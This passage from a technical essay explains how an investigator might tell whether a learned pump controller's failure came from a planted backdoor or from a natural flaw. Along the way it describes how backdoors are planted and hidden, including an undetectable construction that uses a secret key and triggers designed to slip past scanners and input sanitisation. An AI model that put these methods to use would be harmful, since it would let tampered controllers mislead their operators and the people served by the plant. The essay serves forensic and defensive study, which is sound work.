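Networks that nobody has poisoned can behave similarly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant. The constant was close to the best single answer the network could give without looking at the input,

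f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data and L is the penalty for a wrong one. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed terms in the network, which don't depend on the input, increasingly determined the output.

If a pump controller behaved like this, it would fall back on the action that was most common in its training, so the investigator can compare the constant action with that one. If the controller ran one pump on most training nights, a constant "all three" is harder to explain as a fallback. But Kang and colleagues found exceptions, and the image and text models they studied had very many inputs. In a controller with a dozen inputs, an output may instead keep growing as a reading rises, until it reaches the limit of the equipment. A valve that opens fully in every unfamiliar state could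 therefore be a natural failure. The test is even weaker when there are only eight possible actions, because different states will often share an action by chance.

Varied actions don't rule out a backdoor either. Ashcraft and Karra's agent had a constant goal, reaching the lava, but it needed different moves to get there from different squares.

The investigator also moves the inputs in small steps from an ordinary state to the incident state and records the network's score for each action, since the chosen action can only jump from one option to another. Scores that drift steadily as the state becomes less familiar suggest poor extrapolation, while a sudden reversal within a narrow range of states looks more like a trigger. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a sound controller may also switch sharply near a safety limit, and a backdoor's effect can build gradually if the attacker trained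 it on a range of similar states.

### Searching for other failures

Mapping the states around one incident reveals only nearby failures, so finding failure regions elsewhere requires a wider search. Random trials are a poor way to search when failures are rare.

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used a guided search to find failures in a simulated humanoid that fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. That was far too few falls to learn from, so they used training records from earlier versions of the controller, which had fallen much more often. They trained a second network on these records, which gave the starting pose, the stage of training and whether the robot fell, to predict the chance of a fall. They then drew 10,000 poses at random, ran the finished controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. Across five controllers, the search needed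 a median of 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. A typical search took 33 episodes and about six minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final one. In the researchers' simplified example, the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

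where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. Training reduces h but leaves g alone, so an investigator can learn from clumsy early versions which conditions are hard. The researchers acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final controller's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

A planted trigger may break this assumption because, as training proceeds, a poisoned controller gets better at both its ordinary task and responding to the trigger. Its failure rate then falls in normal states and rises in triggered ones, which no single h(θ) can describe. The predictor might rate a triggered state as safe because early versions of the controller handled it no worse than any other. The search also samples only from the normal range of starting conditions, so it would miss any trigger outside that range. The search could still succeed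 if the training records include poisoned episodes marked as failures, but an attacker with access to the records might have removed them. Comparing saved checkpoints directly can show whether the harmful action became more common during training.

More recent methods don't need a history of failures. Lin and colleagues spread tests evenly over the starting conditions, but first run the ones that look hardest from the task description. On the pole-balancing controller, this found a failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing. The gain was smaller on the humanoid, at 525 tests compared with 1,261. Four other published methods did worse than random testing on the pole. Three of them relied on differences in reward, but every successful run earned the same reward. Predictions of difficulty can also be wrong. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the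 failures lay to one side of the predicted spot, and a method guided by reward found them in fewer tests than Lin and colleagues' method.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to propose the inputs. They give it the names of the signals, the results of earlier runs and the time when each run came closest to failing. On a standard set of test problems, which includes a steam condenser run by a neural network, the method needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 safety requirements. On six of them it typically found a failure at the first attempt. The model can do this because a signal name such as "throttle" suggests how to make a car go too fast, a hint it would not have for an arbitrary trigger.

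Other methods reduce the number of slow simulations. Tsujio and colleagues calculate which sequences of control decisions are certain to be safe and search only the rest, which cut search time by up to 98.27% in tests on conventional control code rather than a learned controller. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a fast learned model of the system, then checks every failure on the system itself because some occur only in the model. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) produces varied failures with a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images. In one scenario, an older search method missed two groups of failures that were prominent in brute-force simulation, so a single search may not find every failure region.

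These methods search for unsafe behaviour of any kind, and those that favour hard or physically plausible conditions will tend to find natural failures first. Other tools look for triggers inside the network, but they raise false alarms.

### What a clean test record proves

A vendor may respond to an incident by pointing to a long record of tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate p still compatible with n clean episodes is the one at which such a record had a 5% chance:

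(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 300,000 clean episodes, p is about 1 in 100,000, so the controller could still fail that often. If each episode represents one day and a thousand pumping stations use the same controller, that rate would mean a failure somewhere about every three months. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take three million clean episodes, or about seven years on one machine at the speed of Salaorni and colleagues' simulated water network.

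The bound also applies only to the conditions the tests were drawn from. If no test combined a full tank with near-zero demand, a controller that always starts every pump in that state would still have a perfect record.

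## What the trained network can and cannot show by itself

An investigator may have only the deployed network, since a vendor may withhold its training records or may never have kept them. Researchers have built scanners that look for backdoors using the network alone. Most of these scanners are for image classifiers, and most help a buyer decide whether a network is safe to use. An investigator has to explain a failure that has already happened, which is harder because networks that nobody poisoned also contain triggers.

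### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful method in the TrojAI programme, works backwards from an output to an input pattern that produces it. The scanner takes some ordinary inputs, picks one output as the suspected target, and changes each input x to

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

Here δ is a candidate pattern, m is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel or reading the pattern replaces, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The scanner adjusts m and δ until nearly every altered input gives the target output, while keeping the mask as small as possible. It then repeats the search for the other outputs. Neural Cleanse and ABS report a backdoor if they find a very small trigger, because attackers usually want triggers that people will overlook.

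For the pump controller, x would be a list of twelve readings and the outputs would be the eight combinations of pumps. The scanner would look for the smallest change, to the fewest readings, that turns on all three pumps in several thousand ordinary states. Unlike the constant-action test, this search can find a condition without anyone suspecting it first.

The usual search needs access to the network's internals, but a vendor may supply only a sealed program. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) handle that case by trial and error in *DeBackdoor*. Their scanner starts with a random trigger, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if more inputs switch to the target output. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. The researchers count any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. A buyer can reasonably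 reject the network on that basis, but an investigator still has to find out whether the vulnerability was planted.

Other scanners look for statistical oddities in the weights, without using inputs. Reese and colleagues report that this is fast and works best when the network is small and the examiner has a reference set of similar networks. Plant controllers are often small, but a reference set would have to be made for each plant.

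Unlike a buyer, an investigator has the input from the night of the failure. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes a forensic method that starts from a few attack inputs, splits each one into a clean input and a trigger, and builds scanners for backdoors of the same type. But the method assumes that the inputs came from an attack, which is what the investigator of the burst main is trying to establish.

### Triggers in networks that nobody poisoned

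Clean networks also have triggers, partly because two classes may differ only in a small detail. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made a clean image network label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. They call such weaknesses natural backdoors and argue that nobody should blame a network's makers for them.

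A sound pump controller would have triggers too. If it has learned to run every pump when the tank is nearly empty, a scanner can turn on the pumps in almost any state by replacing the level reading with a very low one. This replacement counts as a trigger, but it only shows that the controller responds to the tank level.

Searching only for small triggers can miss planted backdoors. In the second round of the TrojAI contest, some networks had planted polygon triggers that covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it could raise false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. They estimate that up to 40% of the clean networks had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

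In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for natural equivalents of 20 types of planted backdoor described in the literature. They found equivalents for most of the types, and at least one natural backdoor in every model. In total they found 315 natural backdoors, while scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

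Some of these natural triggers were smaller than planted ones. One patch made an image network misclassify 94% of 50,000 test images while covering 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for the planted patch shown alongside it. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a network's positive or negative rating for 90% of the test reviews. So a small trigger with a high success rate isn't a reliable sign of an attacker.

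Similar weaknesses occur in models that work on computer code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found that natural backdoors were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. On average, these were less effective than planted backdoors, and inputs containing them were harder to separate from ordinary inputs inside the network. The researchers attributed them to biases in the training data, such as a variable name that happened to appear mostly in one class, and found that the training procedure made little difference. Tao and colleagues also attribute natural backdoors mostly to the data, but partly to network design and training.

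The same work on code models found that natural backdoors can carry over to other models with the same training data or design. An investigator could therefore scan a second controller for the same trigger. Finding it would suggest a shared cause, but that cause could be an innocent quirk in the plant's logs or poisoned rows in them. The comparison is informative only if the suspect could not have tampered with the second controller's data and code. If that controller still has the trigger, ordinary training is enough to explain it.

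### Comparing a trigger with ordinary features

EX-RAY is an add-on that tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones after a scanner such as ABS has found them. It rests on the idea that a natural trigger works by imitating the target class, so it should use the same internal features that normally separate that class from the input's original class.

Suppose a trigger makes pictures from class V come out as class T. EX-RAY picks a layer inside the network and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between the two classes to reverse the results. Copying those values from a T picture into a V picture has to turn the V picture into a T, and copying them the other way has to turn the T into a V. The result is a mask, M₁, with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. EX-RAY then computes a second mask, M₂, in the same way from V pictures with and without the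 trigger. It classifies the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. The search for the masks is partly random, so two masks can look different and still do the same job. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in the other's place, and accepts the trigger as natural if the swaps still work on more than 80% of the samples.

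Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can hide signs of V as well as add signs of T. In one clean network, masks that worked in only one direction shared a single entry, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

On the second-round networks with polygon triggers, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 backdoored networks but also 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 19 but missed 56 backdoored networks that ABS had caught. Across all the test sets, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms and increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The largest increase came with triggers that recoloured the whole picture.

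All these tests used image classifiers. For the pump controller, V could be the states in which it normally runs one pump, and T the states in which it normally runs all three. If the conditions on the night of the failure made the controller turn on the pumps through the same neurons that respond to high demand, EX-RAY would classify the trigger as natural.

The test could be wrong in both directions. An attacker could build a trigger out of the ordinary signs of high demand, and the backdoor would then pass as natural. A neglected state could also drive the neurons into a combination that never occurred in training, and an innocent failure would then look planted. The test describes which features the network used, so a "natural" result doesn't show that training was honest.

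### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about what the training data should look like, no scanner can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Networks trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any picture with a hat in it as a cat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and every label was correct, so it isn't obvious why a detector should flag them. In the second, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make a network label it "tennis ball", so an attacker could use the ball as a trigger without poisoning anything.

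Suppose a controller is trained on plant logs that include forty nights when every pump pumped into a nearly full tank with almost no demand, and each night ended without an overflow. Engineers may have been testing the overflow pipe, or an insider may have made up the rows. If the rows are the same in both cases, training with the same code, seed and computer produces identical weights, so no scanner could tell the accident from the attack by examining the network.

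Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, and describe how each assumption can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which isn't true of a trigger such as a hat. A third group assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network on clean data, which fails if the attacker keeps the labels correct. A fourth assumes that every useful feature appears in more examples than the attacker could have altered, but many useful features in real data are rare.

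Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If g(k) is how well a network does on examples with a feature after training on k of them, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted one, they reason, it would make a better trigger anyway, so a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. That makes sense for someone who wants a safe network. An investigator wants to know what happened, and rare emergencies may well be strong features too. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more picture improves the results quickly.

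In one respect, a water network's log is easier to check than a collection of photographs, because water has to balance and pumps have known limits, while nobody has a good theory of what a collection of photographs should contain. An investigator can check whether forty nights in the log are physically possible and whether the motors drew current on those nights. This evidence comes from outside the trained network.

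### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

Even an investigator who has the network, the training data and the training code may be unable to find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for some simple learning methods. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network for approving loans, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

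Their main example uses an older method called random Fourier features. An honest run has two stages. It first draws m random vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution, along with random shifts bᵢ, and never changes them. It then uses the training data to learn one weight wᵢ for each vector. The network's decision on an input x is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

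A dishonest trainer changes only the first stage:

1. The trainer picks a secret key k, which is a list of small changes to the input.
2. The trainer draws vectors gᵢ that look normally distributed, but for which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half.
3. The trainer runs the second stage honestly, on the data and with the code that the client specified.
4. To use the backdoor, someone adds k to an input. Each term inside the cosine shifts by about half a turn, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every cosine changes sign. The sum changes sign too, and the decision is reversed.

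To detect the backdoor, an examiner would have to notice that the vectors line up with a secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm that does this would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and base new encryption methods on them. The result holds even if the examiner sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Only controlling the source of the random numbers would have prevented the attack.

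A second construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. But the researchers did not try to hide this check from someone who reads the weights.

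These proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic problems are hard and that the examiner has limited computing time. The strong version covers random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, a network with one random hidden layer. It doesn't cover deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts all the layers after the random start. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that adjustment. The lattice problems are hard only in many dimensions, so a controller with a dozen readings probably has too few inputs to hide a key this way, though one that reads hundreds of sensors might have enough.

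The incident itself can also provide evidence. Undetectable triggers have to be almost absent from ordinary data, or the backdoored network would perform visibly worse. A burst main would therefore be very unlikely to set one off by chance, so this kind of backdoor is a poor explanation if the readings that night were accurate. If somebody altered the readings and an independent instrument recorded the true ones, the difference between the two is the backdoor's key. In the random-feature construction, an investigator can test this in minutes, because adding the same difference to other inputs reverses those decisions too. The test doesn't work on the signature version, where each input needs a new signature.

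### Scanners for control policies

Unlike a classifier's mistake, which is visible at once, a controller's bad action may not do its damage until hours later. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this delay in two-player games between simulated robots, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The researchers train a new opponent that earns reward whenever the suspect robot loses reward. The opponent acts for a while and then stays still for about 50 steps. If the suspect robot then falls over or loses badly, the method treats the opponent's moves as a possible trigger. The researchers repeat this from many random starts and report that the method separated every backdoored robot from every clean one.

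A pumping station has no opponent, but an investigator could train a program to control demand and valve closures and reward it when the tank overflows. This program would find natural failures as readily as planted backdoors. PolicyCleanse also relies on the backdoored robot failing soon and visibly, so it might miss a backdoor that slowly wears out a pump.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, use a trace that the attack itself can leave. Many training algorithms produce a second network, called a value network, that predicts how much reward will follow from a state. If an attacker rewarded the harmful action, the value network will have learned to expect high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD searches for a small change Δ to the controller's input that raises this prediction, then measures what happens in an unpoisoned simulator:

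φ = (reward with Δ − reward without Δ) / largest possible difference.

φ should be around zero or positive for a clean controller, since the prediction was accurate, and close to −1 for a backdoored one. BIRD raises an alarm at −0.9 or below.

The tests covered nine game settings, each with five backdoored and five clean controllers. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found. A perfect score is 1. In three settings for which they give exact figures, the scores were 1.00, 0.91 and 0.67. The 0.67 is weak, because labelling all ten controllers as backdoored would give the same score. Judging by trigger size did much worse, scoring 0.35, 0.57 and 0.26.

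The idea behind BIRD could help with the burst main, if the vendor still has the value network. A high predicted reward for running every pump into a full tank would mean the network learned in training to predict a good result there. A poisoned reward would have this effect, but so would an unintentional error in the reward or a simulator in which the relief valve always opens. If the failure comes from undertraining, the prediction is a guess and could be high or low. The method needs an accurate simulator to measure the real reward, and its alarm threshold relies on the controller being well trained. An attacker could also supply a harmless value network in place of the real one.

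A third approach, state sanitisation, cleans the input instead of judging the network. Researchers collect normal states, work out which directions they vary in, and remove anything in a new input that points in another direction. If this returns the pumps to normal, the failure depended on the part of the readings that was removed. Chen and colleagues found that the method worked only partly. In the game Breakout, it raised the backdoored controller's score with the trigger present from 8 to 140, but cut its score in normal play from 298 to 142.

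Vyas and colleagues defeated the same method with a trigger that looked like part of the game, a missing tile in Breakout's wall. The gap lay within the range of variation that the method treats as safe, so it still reached the backdoored controller. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses sanitisation to protect controllers of mobile phone networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states, but it explicitly assumes that the trigger lies outside the normal directions. In a plant with a dozen readings, normal operation probably varies in nearly every direction, which would leave little for the method to remove.

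Vyas and colleagues propose watching the network's neurons instead. They trained simple classifiers on neuron activity from clean episodes of the lava game, and the best ones flagged up to 92% of episodes with the lava cross, with 3% false alarms. This is useful for protecting a controller in service, but it has a serious gap for an investigator because the classifiers learn only what normal activity looks like. A full tank with almost no demand might produce strange activity even in a clean controller. The researchers compared the trigger with the sight of the goal, but not with a harmless state that was equally rare.

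Detectors did better in the TrojAI contest, which shows that a naturally occurring trigger doesn't always escape detection. One round used 296 controllers for a similar lava game, and the planted trigger was again a cross that could occur naturally. The 19 detectors that met the organisers' standard scored 0.989 on average, where the score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored controller as more suspicious than a random clean one. In two later rounds, with a memory task and a simulated robot, the averages were 0.947 and 0.950.

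These averages leave out the weaker detectors, and the organisers gave contestants sample networks to tune their detectors on. NIST, which runs the leaderboard, warns that the results show how well a detector works only on that dataset, not in general. In the robot round, accuracy fell from 94% to 84% on the more capable controllers, those that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in one of the test environments. In the memory round, only 5 of 17 detectors gave the right answer on one controller with an unusual trigger pattern.

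Adapting a trigger can also weaken the attack. When Chen and colleagues tried to plant one that changed its shape and position from state to state, it lowered the average score only from 580 to 510.

### The worth of a scan result

A positive scan shows that a compact set of conditions makes the network take the harmful action. After an accident, the investigator already knows of one such set. The scan is more useful if it finds a second trigger, because operators must guard against that one whether it was planted or arose naturally.

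A positive scan result is weak evidence of an attacker by itself. With EX-RAY, the scanner caught 72% of the networks with polygon triggers and raised false alarms on 3.4% of the clean ones. If ten controllers in a thousand had backdoors, a scanner with those rates would flag about 7 of them and 34 clean ones. The false-alarm rate in an investigation is probably higher, because every controller under investigation has already failed somewhere, and the search may find that failure again. A positive result is stronger evidence if the reconstructed trigger includes a signal with no physical meaning, or if the trigger is absent from clean controllers trained on trustworthy data for the same plant.

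A negative scan is evidence only against the kinds of trigger that the scanner can find. Investigators can first check whether it finds the failure they already know about. If it doesn't, a negative result for other triggers means little. They can then measure its detection rate by training a hundred controllers in the same simulator and planting a different backdoor in each, for example fifty triggered by a spare input channel and fifty by a natural combination of level and demand. If the scanner finds 48 of the first kind but only 10 of the second, a negative result on the real controller is good evidence against the first kind of backdoor and almost none against the second.

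## Testing whether training neglected the failing state

If the vendor kept a training log, the log will contain the transitions the controller learned from. An investigator can search it to see whether training ever included a full tank with almost no demand and, if so, what happened.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of training transitions in a chosen neighbourhood around the incident state, say with tank levels within 0.2 metres and demand within 5 cubic metres an hour of the logged values. The episodes those transitions come from are also worth counting, because successive steps are nearly identical. If 600 transitions come from three simulated nights, they are closer to three experiences than to 600.

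The count depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and with twelve readings almost any small neighbourhood will be empty. The distance to the nearest training state avoids this choice:

d(s) = minᵢ √( Σⱼ ((sⱼ − sᵢⱼ) / σⱼ)² ),

where sⱼ is reading j in the incident state, sᵢⱼ is the same reading in training state i, and σⱼ is its standard deviation. A distance of 1.9 means little by itself. The investigator therefore takes several thousand ordinary training states and finds the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in a different episode. If 99% of those distances are below 0.4, the incident state lay well outside the controller's experience.

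For training on logs, Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and suggests two measures. A density ratio compares how often the new controller visits a state with how often the data contain it. A ridge leverage score is

h(s) = φ(s)ᵀ (Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φ(s),

where φ(s) is a list of features describing the state and λ is a small constant. The score is high when a state combines its features in a way that few training states do. A full tank may be common in the data, and so may low demand, while the two hardly ever occur together.

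The investigator then looks at what the controller did on its visits and what reward followed. If it ran the pumps every time, it had no experience of stopping them, so even a thousand visits taught it little. If it often stopped the pumps and earned a good reward, lack of experience is a poor explanation for the failure. If running every pump earned the good reward instead, the fault lies in the simulator, the reward or the data, and could be deliberate.

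Poor coverage alone doesn't rule out a backdoor, because attackers also favour rare states and may delete the poisoned transitions from the log. The investigator can compare the failing state with other neglected states. Suppose the investigator picks 200 possible plant states that are just as far from the training data, and the controller acts sensibly in 190 of them. Poor coverage then leads to a bad action only about 5% of the time, which gives the investigator more reason to look for a further cause.

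### When experience was not enough

A controller can also fail because its training method could not use the experience it had. *Curious Explorer* (2021) illustrates this with two artificial tasks in which reward becomes rarer as a depth setting increases. At a depth of 20, a method for improving exploration greatly helped one learning algorithm, TRPO, but an older algorithm, REINFORCE, earned no reward with or without it. An investigator who tried only REINFORCE might wrongly conclude that exploration was not the problem.

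Steier describes a check for models that are too simple. A value function's estimate of future reward should equal the next reward plus its estimate for the next state, and the Bellman residual is the difference between the two. The check fits a linear value function to transitions from random actions, then measures the residuals on held-out transitions. If the residuals grow as the task gets longer, a linear model is too simple and needs richer features. For a neural network, a more direct test is to train a copy on several thousand correct examples of the failing state. If the copy still can't learn to stop the pumps, more visits to that state in the original training would probably not have helped.

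Sometimes the controller lacks a measurement it needs. If its demand reading is an average over the past six hours, a burst main looks much like an ordinary evening for the first few minutes, and no amount of training will let the controller tell them apart. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, list missing information of this kind among 48 types of fault in reinforcement learning. They built the catalogue from 2,787 posts on programming sites, in which developers described or fixed real bugs. Several of the faults could leave a pump controller unprepared for a rare state:

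- Training stops after too few iterations.
- Every episode starts from the same state, so the controller seldom explores states far from it.
- The code does not scale the readings, or scales them badly.
- The program marks the end of an episode wrongly. If it treats an overflow as a time limit, the algorithm may go on counting reward that the station could no longer earn.
- The replay buffer, the store of past transitions that some algorithms learn from, is too small or contains too little of one kind of experience, and the controller forgets what it once learned.

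An investigator should count visits to the failing state separately for each stage of training, because the replay buffer may discard early visits. A controller might meet 500 full-tank nights in its first week of training and none later. If the buffer holds only the latest million transitions, newer ones will eventually replace all the data from those nights, but the total count will still be 500.

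The catalogue can't show how common these bugs are in plant controllers, since it comes from public posts by users of general software. Finding one doesn't show whether it was accidental, because an insider could introduce the same bug on purpose.

A controller can do much worse outside the conditions in which its developers tuned it. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to test a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from a single starting condition, where it succeeded 90.11% of the time. In 1,152 new trials, which varied the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre and other settings, it completed the turn to the same tolerance only 18.7% of the time. The success rate fell to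 16.9% when the car also had to have stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

No trial passed in any weather when the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. With longer waits, between 17.0% and 27.1% passed. The researchers also varied the time of day, which should affect only the lighting, and 16.8% of trials passed by day and 17.0% at night. An investigator can include an irrelevant setting like this to check that the test is working.

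The fall to 16.9% overstates the effect of unfamiliar conditions because the grid also varied two of the controller's own switching thresholds. Six of the twelve threshold combinations never passed, while the best passed 56.2% of the time. The controller was a tuned schedule of commands rather than a neural network. Only 4.9% of trials in fog passed, but the cars in those trials were already rolling at the start, so fog may not have caused the low pass rate. The simulator also produced sideways forces that no tyre could generate on asphalt, so it may have caused some of the failures.

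### A natural flaw that looks planted

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human professional, learned mainly by playing against itself. It has a weakness that could easily be mistaken for a backdoor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo, and this attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise played so badly that it lost to human amateurs.

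A narrow pattern reliably caused KataGo to make a disastrous mistake, although it otherwise played superbly and years of public use had not exposed the flaw. Yet there is no sign that anyone poisoned KataGo, and other programs have the same flaw. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should not beat these programs at all. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help.

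In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, gives a likely explanation. In Go, a group of stones survives if it has enough empty points around it or safely enclosed within it. The network seems to estimate this by adding up those points along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring-shaped group has no ends, so the network counts the same points several times and rates the group as safe. The shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, and in some of the rest the group survives anyway, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better rule.

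A pump controller could learn a faulty shortcut in the same way. It might treat falling pressure as a sign of high demand, which is almost always correct but is wrong when a main bursts.

KataGo also shows a limit of measuring distance to the training data. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A distance based on the stones would put these positions close together, even though the network handles the ring badly. For a plant, an investigator should also measure distance using quantities engineers consider important, such as the difference between water pumped and water consumed.

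Later results make it doubtful that lack of experience was the whole problem. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. New attackers beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. They beat the May 2024 version in 56%, even when KataGo examined 65,536 possible continuations per move. The researchers also trained a defender and an attacker in alternation for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender used a smaller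 search. Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training, but the networks did not generalise well from one shape of ring to another.

The network's design isn't the sole cause either. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a different design, a vision transformer, on games it played against itself. A ring attacker beat it in 78% of games. They suspect the cause is the shared method of learning from self-play, or deep learning more generally. KataGo has since released its own transformer network, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* (2026), but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the change of design alone to remove the flaw.

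### Comparing checkpoints

Saved checkpoints let an investigator see how a failure developed. Uesato and colleagues' failure search relied on natural weaknesses shrinking with training, whereas a planted response should strengthen as the controller trains on more poisoned steps. This is an inference from how training works, so it provides a clue rather than an established test.

An investigator can check whether training was shrinking a weakness by measuring the size of the failure region at each checkpoint. The incident state alone can't show this, because the final checkpoint fails there by definition. Suppose the investigator tests every checkpoint on the same 10,000 combinations of level and demand. If an early checkpoint starts all the pumps at 2,400 of them and the final one at 150, the failure looks like the remains of a weakness that training had mostly removed. If the count instead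 rises from zero to 150 while performance elsewhere improves, something in training caused the controller to learn the harmful action.

Even if training taught the controller to fail, the cause may be accidental. The relief-valve error in the simulator would also make the failure region grow with training. A replay buffer that discards early experience can also make a weakness reappear late in training.

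KataGo is another counterexample. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest version also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack that beat the earliest of the three did not work well on the later two. Natural weaknesses can therefore appear as a controller improves, perhaps because it has only then learned the shortcut that fails. This evidence is indirect, since an early version may escape an attack by playing differently and never forming the ring.

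Further training can even make a controller worse overall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Radiative Heat Transfer Optimization Problems* (2024) describes how this can happen when an algorithm stops exploring and relies on an imperfect estimate of which actions yield high reward. The algorithm then trains heavily on situations that a good policy would seldom reach, and loses some of what it had learned about better situations.

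Poisoning may not follow the pattern either. If an attacker poisons only the first part of training, later clean experience may weaken the response, so it shrinks like a natural flaw. If the vendor started from an already backdoored network, the response will appear in the first checkpoint. A sudden jump between two checkpoints is still useful, because the investigator can focus on the training log, code changes and data from that interval.

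### Retraining the controller

Retraining is the closest an investigator can come to an experiment on the cause. The investigator trains new controllers, changing one part of the original process at a time, and checks whether the failure returns. The table gives the main comparisons, all of which use new seeds because a single run could fail or succeed by luck.

| What changes | If the failure returns | If it does not return |
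|---|---|---|
| Only the seeds | The cause is probably in the original data, simulator, reward or code, and may be innocent or planted | The original run was unlucky, or someone tampered with a part of it that the retraining did not reuse |
| More experience of the failing state | Undertraining becomes less likely; simulator error, a faulty reward, a missing measurement or poisoning remain | Undertraining becomes more likely, though correct examples may also have overwritten a backdoor |
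| The same amount of extra ordinary experience | Training was probably not just too short | Training was probably too short overall |
| Independently produced data, simulator and code | The task or the learning method probably causes the failure naturally | Something in the original ingredients probably caused it |

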